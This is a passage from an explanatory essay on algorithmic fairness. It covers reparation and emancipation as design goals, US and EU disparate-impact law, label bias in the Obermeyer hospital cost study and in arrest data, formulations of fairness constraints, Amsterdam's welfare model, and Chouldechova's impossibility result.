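Davis's evidence against fairness methods is weaker than the principle. Davis observes that bias persists despite years of research and millions of dollars in grants, and concludes that fairness isn't working. But bias might persist because few companies use the methods, or because algorithms cause only a small part of it. Davis agrees that technology is often a small part of the remedy. Reparation has no comparable record to judge it by. Davis and Williams (2026) have since expanded the proposal into a book, *The Injustice of Fairness*.

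It is harder to decide who should compensate whom, and by how much. The state underfunded the schools, but the 75 applicants in group A who scored between 80 and 85 lose their places. If poor funding lowered pupils' scores by 6 points instead of 10, group B would get 145 places. An average adjustment would also be too small for pupils who lost 20 points and too large for those who lost none. A student admitted with an unadjusted score of 76 may still need extra teaching in subjects such as calculus, because the adjustment doesn't change what the student knows.

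Some of these objections have practical answers. The state, as the debtor, could pay for 75 more places, so that the university admits 175 people from group B and still takes 250 from group A. Courts also routinely award damages on uncertain estimates, since the alternative is to award nothing. Another answer is to treat reparation as building a juster world, which does not require anyone to calculate a debt. Zhang (2023), in *Redress and worldmaking*, notes that philosophers dispute what "reparations" means, and the word "worldmaking" in the title suggests this aim. Davis likewise calls algorithmic reparation a "worldbuilding project". But this reading makes it difficult to tell reparation from anti-subordination.

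### Emancipation

People who make emancipation the goal tend to ask why the model serves the university at all. *Emancipatory Information Retrieval* (Mitra, 2025) calls on researchers who build search engines and recommendation systems to challenge every form of human oppression. It adapts three tasks from the sociologist Erik Olin Wright: diagnose the harm, imagine workable alternatives, and explain how the research would bring them about. Researchers would judge their work more by changes in society and less by scores on shared benchmarks. The proposal has already influenced one track at the European Conference on Information Retrieval, which for 2026 replaced its list of desirable system features, such as fairness, with outcomes such as racial and disability justice. The track also began requiring papers to explain how they would lead to change.

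In *Data Feminism for AI*, Klein and D'Ignazio (2024) offer seven principles, including examining power, challenging it and embracing pluralism, and consider adding two more, on consent and environmental impact. In housing, for example, they would build systems that serve tenants. Landlords use software that rates tenants from eviction records, arrest records and credit scores, though the records are often of poor quality. Tenants have no equivalent tool for finding out whether a landlord evicts people unfairly or neglects repairs.

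The equivalent here would serve applicants. It might show families how much the state spends on their school, what each degree requires and how the university scored earlier applicants, and it could help them gather evidence for a campaign over funding. Its objective might be the number of young people who can take up a course they have chosen, though its designers would want to ask those young people first. This standard is much less help with the original problem, because somebody must still decide who gets the 350 places.

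A redesign also risks telling people what they ought to want. Mitra hopes for systems informed by feminist, queer, decolonial and abolitionist thought that would help dismantle capitalist structures. But families in group B might prefer exam coaching, jobs in banking and a traditional religious life. A designer who overrode those preferences for the families' own good would be restricting them again.

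Mitra anticipates some of this by not describing any particular future and leaving that to a shared process. Defenders can add that hardship shapes what people want, so a pupil who has never met an engineer may not think of becoming one. That is a reason to show the pupil more possibilities, but not to choose among them on the pupil's behalf. Mitra's version still settles in advance which structures are oppressive, so a community could choose its own future but would have less room to dispute that judgment.

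### Two applicants on the borderline

The totals don't show all of the disagreement. Alice and Bilal, for example, are exceptions to the general pattern. Alice, in group A, scored 83 at an underfunded school, and Bilal, in group B, scored 78 at an expensive private one.

| Standard | What the model maximises | Places (A / B) | Alice | Bilal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | Predicted grades | 250 / 100 | In | Out |
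| Anti-subordination, with a large λ | Predicted grades minus a penalty for the gap | 175 / 175 | Out | In |
| Reparation for lost funding | Grades predicted after restoring lost points | About 175 / 175 | In | Out |
| Emancipation | Whatever applicants decide they need | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

Anti-subordination and reparation policies admit almost the same number of applicants from each group but lead to opposite decisions about Alice and Bilal. A reparation policy admits Alice because underfunding harmed her, and rejects Bilal because it didn't harm him. A supporter of anti-subordination can answer that Bilal belongs to a group with too few graduates, and that his success could help change the group's standing. If the state owed its debt to group B as a whole, reparation would favour Bilal too.

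### The case for neutrality

Some opponents of redesign go beyond defending equal treatment of applicants and hold that an objective that weighs groups is itself discriminatory, or an attempt to build an ideology into a machine. The Office of Legal Counsel makes the discrimination charge in its 2026 opinion on employment law. Nearly every hiring test produces different results for some pair of groups, so an employer who is liable for differences has a reason to use race to even out its numbers. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam on which white candidates did better. The city threw out the results for fear of a lawsuit, and people who had earned promotion lost it because of their race.

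In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a lawsuit, so the law already punished this kind of overreaction. Still, a cautious employer may quietly change a test long before any court gets involved, which is what the Office of Legal Counsel worries about.

The Office of Legal Counsel's argument applies even to the model that uses rank in school, which ignores race. The office maintains that a neutral rule counts as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On this view, the university could adopt the rank model to find talented pupils, but adopting the same model to admit more of group B would be unlawful. The office's authorities for this step include Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a case about a selective high school in Virginia, so the point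 is far from settled.

The complaint about ideology is broader. Citizens disagree about which groups are oppressed and what anyone owes them, and choosing λ means writing one side's answer into a formula. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users has no mandate to do that. Critics of this complaint respond that predicting grades from an exam also expresses a view, namely that places should go to the students whom the present school system prepared best. They are right that no objective is free of values, but rewarding an achievement open to members of any group differs from rewarding membership itself. The difference shrinks when the state has made the achievement much harder for one group, as it has here.

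### Two executive orders and what followed

In April 2025, President Trump made the neutrality view federal policy by signing an executive order that aims to end disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in McGuireWoods, 2025). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so as of late 2026 the order's effect varies by area of law.

The change is large in education. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans racial discrimination by institutions that receive federal money, which include most universities. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules in December 2025 without taking public comment. Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme, lists the transport, interior, commerce and agriculture departments among those that did the same. The U.S. Department of Education followed in July 2026, arguing that the old rules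 had effectively forced schools into "racial balancing". Private individuals have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, so federal agencies were the main enforcers. A university that admits half of group A and a fifth of group B now faces little legal risk under Title VI unless someone can show that it intended to discriminate.

Employment law has changed less, because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII of the same act in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion accepts a narrow form of the claim as a way of detecting hidden intent. The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which asked for it, and workers can still sue. The commission withdrew two documents nearly 40 years old on June 30, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old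 Guidance* (2026). It has also sent the White House a proposal to scrap its guidelines on hiring tests for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

Fair lending rules are in dispute. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau eliminated or narrowed three long-standing protections in its rules on equal access to credit, and the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged this in federal court on October 29 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). By contrast, fourteen state attorneys general declared in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*), and New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association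 is suing to block New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Even the federal government still looks at group results. In July 2025 the attorney general recommended that federally funded institutions check the racial impact of their neutral criteria. The law firm Pillsbury sees a tension between that advice and the new Title VI rule. The two are consistent if the checks are meant only to catch disguised discrimination.

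The second order, from July 2025, concerns the AI that federal agencies buy. In the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Trump describes "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies that developers build into AI. His example is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American founders. This supports the neutrality view, because the developer's concern for representation produced false pictures of history. But because the order singles out one ideology while demanding neutrality, readers may suspect that it takes a side.

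In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) turned the order into purchasing rules for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. OMB's memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to require compliance in their contracts. The models must put accuracy and objectivity first and may not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas" (quoted in Government Executive, 2025). Hickok (2026) criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

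These rules are in force and spreading. A standard contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, took effect on October 19, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). The Pentagon issued guidance that same month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to parts of a draft of the clause, and its "unbiased AI principles" were among the points of contention (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless the office's director extends it. These rules don't govern how a university ranks applicants, but a company that sells one chatbot to everybody may change it for all its customers to satisfy the government.

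### European law

The European Union has kept the approach that the US government is abandoning. Its Race Equality Directive of 2000, which covers education, prohibits indirect discrimination. A rule that appears neutral is indirectly discriminatory if it puts people of one racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Claimants do not have to prove intent. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, ruled similarly in 2007 against the Czech Republic, which had placed Roma children in special schools based on tests that were supposedly the same for everyone.

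The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software that decides university admission as high-risk and requires examining the training data of such systems for biases that could lead to discrimination. Proving a racial disparity can be difficult, because many European countries collect little information about race.

European judges have also set limits on favouring a disadvantaged group. The directive permits measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to race. But in 2000, in a case about Swedish professorships, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that gave posts to less qualified candidates of the under-represented sex. The case concerned sex and jobs, so it doesn't settle the law on race and admissions. A European university would have to justify using the exam alone if the rank model worked equally well, but a court might reject an automatic ten-point bonus for everyone in group B.

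## Choosing what the system predicts

Changing the label avoids part of the dispute over favouring groups. The designer keeps the same inputs, fitting method and threshold, but has the model predict something else. If the old label understated one group's needs, a better one can bring that group more help without anyone entering race into a formula. People who want equal treatment can support the change because it treats equally needy people alike, and people who want to end group subordination can support it for its results. (On the Office of Legal Counsel's view of hiring tests, it would still matter why an employer made the change.)

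### When the label is wrong for one group

Label bias arises when the recorded outcome differs from the outcome of interest, and differs more for one group than another. Suppose a hospital wants to find its sickest patients, and its records show what each patient's care cost. Care for patients in group A costs $2,000 a year per chronic illness. For patients in group B it costs only $1,500, because they have more trouble getting appointments. Care for a patient in group B with four illnesses costs $6,000, the same as for a patient in group A with three, so a model that predicts cost perfectly gives both the same score.

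The harm comes from the difference in cost per illness between the groups. If everyone cost $1,500 per illness, the model would rank patients correctly. Random billing errors would also do little harm, because they tend to cancel out over many patients. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) attributes the problem to a gap between the label and the true outcome that varies with the inputs.

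Label bias is easy to confuse with unrepresentative data or with an inaccurate model, but it needs a different remedy.

| Fault | What is wrong | How to detect it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | The files hold few or untypical records from one group | The model predicts the label badly for that group | Collect more records from that group |
| Inaccurate model | The formula misses patterns that the files contain | The model predicts the label badly in general | Fit a better model |
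| Label bias | The label understates or overstates the real outcome for one group | Compare the scores with another measure of the real outcome | Change the label |

When labels are biased, more records of the same kind only make the model better at predicting the wrong thing. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives two common sources of label bias: police make more arrests in poorer neighbourhoods, and people with poor access to doctors go undiagnosed.

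### A hospital tool that predicted cost

The best-known case comes from American hospitals, many of which run "care management" programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to decide who should get them. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year.

In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues analysed one such tool in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, published in *Science*. They had access, rare for outside researchers, to the tool's inputs, label and scores, together with the patients' medical records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict each patient's total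 medical cost in the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings pointed the same way. At a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatic group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (The swap relied on patients' actual health that year, which a real tool has to predict, so no tool could be expected to match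 it.)

The tool looked fair when judged by cost, the label it was trained to predict. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting transport or time off work, doctors' prejudice, and patients' distrust of the health system. Any tool that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

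### Retraining on other labels

The hospital wanted to find people with complex health needs, but its files had no column for need. Somebody had to turn that vague aim into a variable the files did contain, a step researchers call problem formulation. Cost was a reasonable choice because the programme was partly meant to save money, sick people cost more on average, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used tools.

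Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the choice mattered by training three new models on two-thirds of their data and testing them on the rest. The models differed only in the label they predicted: total cost, avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

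| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. That group then accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%, which matters only if the aim is to find expensive patients. Even a hospital concerned only with its budget has a reason to stop predicting total cost, because the programme can't prevent most spending. It works mainly by preventing emergencies. Predicting avoidable cost captured more of the spending on emergencies and raised the Black share by half.

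Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be chance. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data on about 3.7 million patients. At equal scores, Black patients in this data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the tool's sample, inputs and training process, but replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The difference fell by 84%, to 7,758.

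Obermeyer and colleagues conclude from this that "label biases are fixable". They mean that developers can fix them by choosing a better label, without a new statistical technique or fairness rule, though finding that label takes knowledge of the field and some trial and error. The results support this for a hospital with rich medical records, but they don't establish that the new label is free of bias. A chronic condition enters the files only after a doctor diagnoses it, so a count of conditions will also miss some illness among people who rarely see a doctor. The researchers also didn't test whether patients got healthier, because they only used the new models to re-sort old records.

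### What became of the fix

Soon after the study appeared, New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group to show that its tool did not discriminate or to stop using it. UnitedHealth answered that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*. Its subsidiary Optum, which developed the tool, had confirmed the researchers' results and worked with them on the new label. But in a news report reprinted by the AI Incident Database, Optum called their conclusion "misleading", because hospitals were also supposed to rely on other information and on doctors' expertise.

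The researchers had hoped to include the improvements in a later version, but there seems to be no public account of a hospital using an improved version. Obermeyer (2024) told the US Senate in written evidence, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". So the best-known repair in the field has been demonstrated on past data, but its effect on patients is unknown.

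Later work has mostly confirmed this explanation. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used a measure of how differently an algorithm learns from each group's records. Among high-risk patients, the gap between Black and White patients was large when the label was cost and statistically indistinguishable from zero when the label was chronic conditions. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, used an artificial version of the data that the original team had released and found that giving a model more inputs can make it worse at finding sick patients when the label is biased.

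Some tools may not have this fault. The consulting firm Milliman (2020) tested two of its own diagnosis-based models on Medicare patients and found no sign of racial bias by the definition used in the *Science* study. Milliman had an interest in that result, but a tool built around diagnoses would plausibly do better than one built around spending.

### Arrests in place of crimes

Hospitals had a second measure of illness to compare with cost, but courts have no equivalent for crime. Judges use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime, and developers train the scores on arrests because nobody keeps a record of all the crimes people commit.

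It is also unclear in which direction arrests are biased as a measure of offending. Ample evidence shows that police are more likely to arrest members of racial minorities for drug and traffic offences. Some researchers therefore prefer to predict arrests for violent crimes, where police have less discretion. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) used police reports of violent crimes in 16 US states from 2007 to 2016 to test this measure. The analysis covered only crimes with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or White. Police arrested 56% of the White offenders and 42% of the Black offenders. The gap was wide for robbery (36% against 19%) and narrow for rape (27% against 25%).

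Much of the gap came from where people lived. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that arrest rates may be low in places with many Black offenders because police put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them.

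Suppose that 20% of the people released in each city go on to commit one assault. If the arrest rates above hold, 5.2% of those released in Memphis and 10.8% of those released in Nashville will be arrested for it. A model that predicts arrest perfectly will rate the Nashville defendants as about twice as dangerous, even though both groups commit assault at the same rate.

Dividing each score by the local arrest rate would recover the 20% only if someone knew the true rate. The police reports leave out unreported crimes, and Fogliato and colleagues conclude that these data alone can't correct the problem. Likewise, the statistical method that Mikhaeil and colleagues propose improves predictions only when modellers already know a lot about how the label came to be recorded. When they know little, it can only show how much the predictions depend on their guesses. Correction is harder still because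 police patrols affect which arrests the next model learns from.

Courts can still improve the arrest label slightly. A court that wants to prevent violence should not train its model on drug arrests. But switching to violent arrests may turn an overestimate of the risk from Black defendants into an underestimate in some cities, and no one has the data to measure how large that underestimate would be.

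### Managers' ratings in place of good work

An employer wants to know who would do a job well, but its files usually contain hiring decisions and managers' ratings instead. If a manager underrates women, a model trained on those ratings learns to underrate them too. The usual fairness checks may not catch this. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) describes a company that trains a model to predict performance reviews from CVs and tests it for fairness against those same reviews. If the reviews are biased, the model can pass the test because of that bias.

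The employer could instead predict sales, errors or how long people stay. But sales depend on who gets the rich territories, and women may leave early because a manager harasses them. Combining several measures helps if they are wrong in different ways. Ratings also exist only for people the company hired, just as the lender sees repayment only from people who got loans.

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes a test that doesn't need the true outcome. The developer names one or more acceptable outcomes, such as grades or later employment, and an unacceptable one, such as race. After recalibrating the scores for each outcome, the developer compares the model's average losses:

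loss when predicting race > loss when predicting each acceptable outcome

The model passes only if the data give strong evidence for this inequality. In a university admissions example, a model passed the test for gender but not for race. Failing doesn't prove that the model is in effect predicting race, since there may be too little data to tell. When a model fails, Coston advises going back to problem formulation and asking whether anyone should be predicting this outcome at all.

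The test would probably catch a model that did little more than detect race or sex, but it is less useful for milder bias. If managers mark women down slightly, a model can reproduce that bias and still pass, because it can predict the managers' ratings much better than it predicts sex.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions made a different mistake in choosing a label. It wanted to find fraudulent welfare claims, but fraud depends on what the claimant intended. According to Coston, the label it used was whether a claim contained an inaccuracy, which grouped honest mistakes with fraud. Investigators could partly fix this by recording which errors they believed were deliberate, but those records would carry the investigators' prejudices.

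### Outcomes under a different decision

A model can mislead even when the records are accurate and measure the right kind of thing. In the mid-1990s the computer scientist Rich Caruana worked on a project to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. The label was whether the patient died, which the records showed accurately. But one of the project's models learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors often sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the model would have sent these patients home.

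Suppose that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die under ordinary care, and 5% of those with asthma die under intensive care. The hospital's files contain both figures. But the doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know what percentage of patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, which might be 20%. The files don't contain that figure because the hospital rightly never treated them that way.

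In *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, Tal (2023) calls this mismatch target specification bias. Decision-makers usually want to know what would happen under a different decision, but labels can record only what did happen. When a system predicts cost in place of illness, a better label can largely fix the problem. In the pneumonia case, death was already the right kind of outcome to predict, so there was no better label to find. Adding more data from the same hospital or equalising error rates between patient groups would have repeated the error.

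Tal's remedy comes from the science of measurement. The definition of a second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which doesn't exist, so physicists study how their clocks differ from that ideal, correct for the difference and report the remaining uncertainty. Similarly, doctors and developers would describe an imagined situation in which the things they want to hold equal are equal, such as the treatment every patient receives, and estimate how the records differ from it. They might use a simpler model whose rules doctors can read, like the one that revealed the asthma problem, or statistical methods for separating cause from coincidence. All of this depends on assumptions about medicine that can't be fully checked against the data.

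The problem also affects the *Science* study. A care programme does the most good if it enrols the patients it would help most, and they may not be the sickest. Someone with six advanced illnesses might gain less from a nurse's weekly call than someone with uncontrolled diabetes. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals assume need and benefit go together. A hospital with too few places on its programme could collect some of the missing evidence by drawing lots among eligible patients and comparing those who got a place with those who didn't, but it would be unethical to allocate intensive care for asthma this way.

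Tal also argues that correcting the target can make a model both fairer and more accurate, contrary to the common view that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. This is true if accuracy means closeness to what the doctor wants to know. But the corrected model will match the recorded deaths less closely, so a developer who reports only how well it matches them will appear to have made the model worse.

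### The objection that a better label still serves whoever picks it

A critic can accept everything in the *Science* study and still object that it doesn't change who holds power. UnitedHealth's answer to the regulators was correct on its own terms, because the company had set out to predict cost and did. *Introducing the Team Card* traces the bias to how the problem was defined, particularly whether the tool exists to cut costs or to widen access to care. A hospital that switches to predicting avoidable costs will help more Black patients, but it will still be serving its budget. A patient whose arthritis is painful but never leads to an emergency will score low on that label, whatever their race. Changing the label also doesn't add places, so every patient who gains one displaces another.

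The usual reply is that naming the label lets people argue about it. Someone who sees the three labels side by side can ask why the hospital prefers the one that finds the fewest chronic illnesses. In the 2024 evidence, Obermeyer proposed barring developers of cost predictors from claiming that their tools predict "health needs". A buyer or regulator could then test a tool's output on independent data, without seeing its code or knowing why it might be biased. Obermeyer (2025) made much the same case to the House of Representatives in *Testimony Before the Committee on Oversight & Government Reform*, adding that only a randomised trial can show how a tool affects patients' health.

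The reply is partly right. A patient, a nurse or a senator can judge whether to rank patients by cost or by illness without any mathematics, which is rarely true of disputes about how to fit a model. But stating the label isn't enough to reveal the harm. UnitedHealth didn't hide that the model predicted cost, yet researchers needed tens of thousands of medical records to show what that meant for Black patients. Patients also don't buy the software, so even after the harm was public, they had no way to make a hospital change the label.

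## Adding fairness requirements to the objective

A model trained on a sound label still makes mistakes, and because training minimises only average error, those mistakes may fall mostly on one group. To address this, designers can add a requirement about groups to the objective. The four main ways of doing this can lead to different models.

### Four ways to write the requirement

The earlier example of uneven errors had 90 people from a majority group, 10 from a minority, and two models to choose from. Suppose the designer can build two more.

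| | Majority error | Minority error | Average error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 5% | 40% | 8.5% | 35 points |
| Model 2 | 8% | 15% | 8.7% | 7 points |
| Model 3 | 12% | 14% | 12.2% | 2 points |
| Model 4 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 0 |

Ordinary training picks model 1. A fairness penalty adds the gap between the groups to the quantity that training minimises:

objective = average error + λ × | majority error − minority error |

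The vertical bars mean the size of the difference, whichever group is worse off, and λ sets the weight on the gap, as it did for the university. Model 1 scores 0.085 + 0.35λ and model 2 scores 0.087 + 0.07λ, so model 2 has the lower score once λ passes about 0.007. Model 3 has the lowest score from 0.7 and model 4 from 1.4. Switching from model 1 to model 2 removes most of the gap and raises average error by only 0.2 percentage points. The next two switches raise it by 3.5 and 2.8 points.

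The data can't determine what λ should be, and few people have a view about a number like 0.7. *Finding Pareto trade-offs in fair and accurate detection of toxic speech* (Gupta, Kovatchev and colleagues, 2025) suggests letting people see the results before they choose. One standard detector, trained only for overall accuracy, correctly classified 90.4% of posts by White authors and 84.5% of posts by African American authors. The researchers trained a second network to generate the detector's settings for any balance between accuracy and fairness, so that people can see the whole range of trade-offs and choose one.

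Penalties also pose a technical problem because training changes a model's settings a little at a time, and a tiny change usually moves nobody across the threshold. The error rates then stay the same and don't indicate which direction would narrow the gap. Designers therefore penalise a smooth stand-in, such as the difference in average scores, and the real gap can persist while the stand-in shrinks. Gupta and colleagues derived a smooth version of the gap in accuracy that balanced accuracy between groups better than earlier stand-ins did on two datasets and three kinds of network. But equal accuracy is a weak requirement, because a detector could be right equally often about two groups while wrongly flagging harmless posts by one and missing toxic posts by the other.

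A hard limit replaces the weight with a ceiling, ε:

minimise average error, subject to | majority error − minority error | ≤ ε

A ceiling of 10 points selects model 2, a ceiling of 5 selects model 3, and a ceiling of 1 selects model 4. Regulators can check a ceiling easily. But with a ceiling of 5, a gap of 4.9 points passes and a gap of 5.1 fails, and the designer may never notice what they gave up to remove the last few points. A careless limit can also lead to a useless model, because a model that flags nobody has a false positive rate of zero in every group.

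The third method ignores the gap and minimises the error of whichever group fares worst:

minimise the larger of (majority error, minority error)

This selects model 3, whose worst figure is 14%. Compared with model 2, it makes 3.6 more mistakes about the 90 people in the majority and 0.1 fewer about the 10 in the minority. A worst-group objective favors even the slightest gain for the worst-off group, whatever the loss to the other group, as long as the other group doesn't become the worst-off. If bad records make one group's labels close to random, no model can predict them well, and training will reduce everyone else's accuracy while trying to fit them.

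Reweighting leaves the objective's form alone and makes some past cases count for more:

weighted loss = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × ℓ( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Here wᵢ is the weight on case i. If each minority case counts nine times, the two groups count equally. The weighted errors of the four models are then 22.5%, 11.5%, 13% and 15%, so model 2 has the lowest. Reweighting is popular because it works with almost any fitting software, but it doesn't guarantee a limit on the gap, so the designer has to fit the model, measure the result and adjust the weights. Heavy weights on a few cases also make the model depend more on the peculiarities of those cases.

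### Levelling down

Model 4 treats the groups exactly alike, yet both would be better off with model 3. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other. It is easy to do in software, because a designer can worsen the predictions about a group by hiding useful information from the model or deciding some cases by lot.

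A sensible rule is to reject a model only when an available alternative is better for one group and no worse for the other. This eliminates model 4 but keeps the models that involve a trade-off between the groups. Forbidding any change that leaves a group worse off than before would be too strict, because it would rule out model 2, which raises the majority's error from 5% to 8% but cuts the minority's from 40% to 15%.

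Defenders of strict equality have other replies. Hardt argues that under a fairness requirement, bad predictions hurt the decision-maker instead of the person judged, which gives the decision-maker a motive to improve them. A lender stuck with model 4 loses money on both groups, so it has a reason to collect more data about the minority. A welfare office has less motive, because it loses little when it investigates an innocent person. Some people also think that equality between groups is worth having even when it makes predictions no more accurate for anyone, since a group that officials wrongly suspect more often has a lower standing. That argument is hard to extend to a policy of wrongly suspecting more people from the other group. The objection to levelling down is weakest where the number of places is fixed, as with the university's 350, because every place one applicant loses goes to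 another.

### The arithmetic of Amsterdam's first model

Amsterdam tried hard to build a fair model. Caseworkers there review each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the caseworkers' initial review. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them justified, and less bias.

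*Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports that the city trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 inputs, including applicants' assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city also chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. An advisory council that included benefit recipients still wanted the project stopped.

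Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* presents the results for each group, which Amsterdam gave to reporters. A flag is "wrong" here if the application did not need investigating.

| First model | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of flags that were wrong (false discovery rate, FDR) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
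| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (false positive rate, FPR) | 43.88% | 25.86% |

Three of these measures suggest that the model was harsher on non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate suggests the reverse, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more often a mistake.

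The table's figures are enough to calculate the base rates, the share of applicants in each group who needed investigation. Out of 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the model flagged 530, about 354 correctly and 177 (a third) wrongly. Those 177 were 43.88% of the applicants who needed no investigation, so about 403 needed none and the other 597 did need one. That is a base rate of about 60%, and the model flagged 354 of the 597, or 59%. The same steps for 1,000 Dutch applicants give a base rate of about 47%, and the model flagged 44% of those who needed investigation.

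These base rates resemble those in the training files, where investigators had labelled more than half of the cases as worth investigating. Among ordinary applicants, by contrast, caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of beneficiaries.

One equation connects the measures. Let p be the base rate and TPR the true positive rate, the share of true cases that the model catches. In a group of people, the wrong flags are FPR × (1 − p) of the total and the right flags are TPR × p. The ratio of wrong flags to right ones is also FDR/(1 − FDR), by definition. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives:

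FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR

This is 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259 for Dutch applicants, and both results match the table.

Now suppose the city had required that 36% of flags be wrong in both groups and that the model catch 50% of true cases in both. The last two terms are then the same for both groups, so the false positive rates differ only because of the first term, the base rate. The false positive rate is 42% for non-Dutch applicants and 25% for Dutch ones, and no training method could change these rates while meeting both requirements.

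### What the theorem rules out

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this equation in 2017, and an impossibility theorem follows from it. If two groups have different base rates, neither of them 0 or 100%, no rule can give both groups the same false discovery rate, false positive rate and true positive rate. The only exceptions are rules that never flag anyone wrongly and, trivially, rules that never catch a true case.

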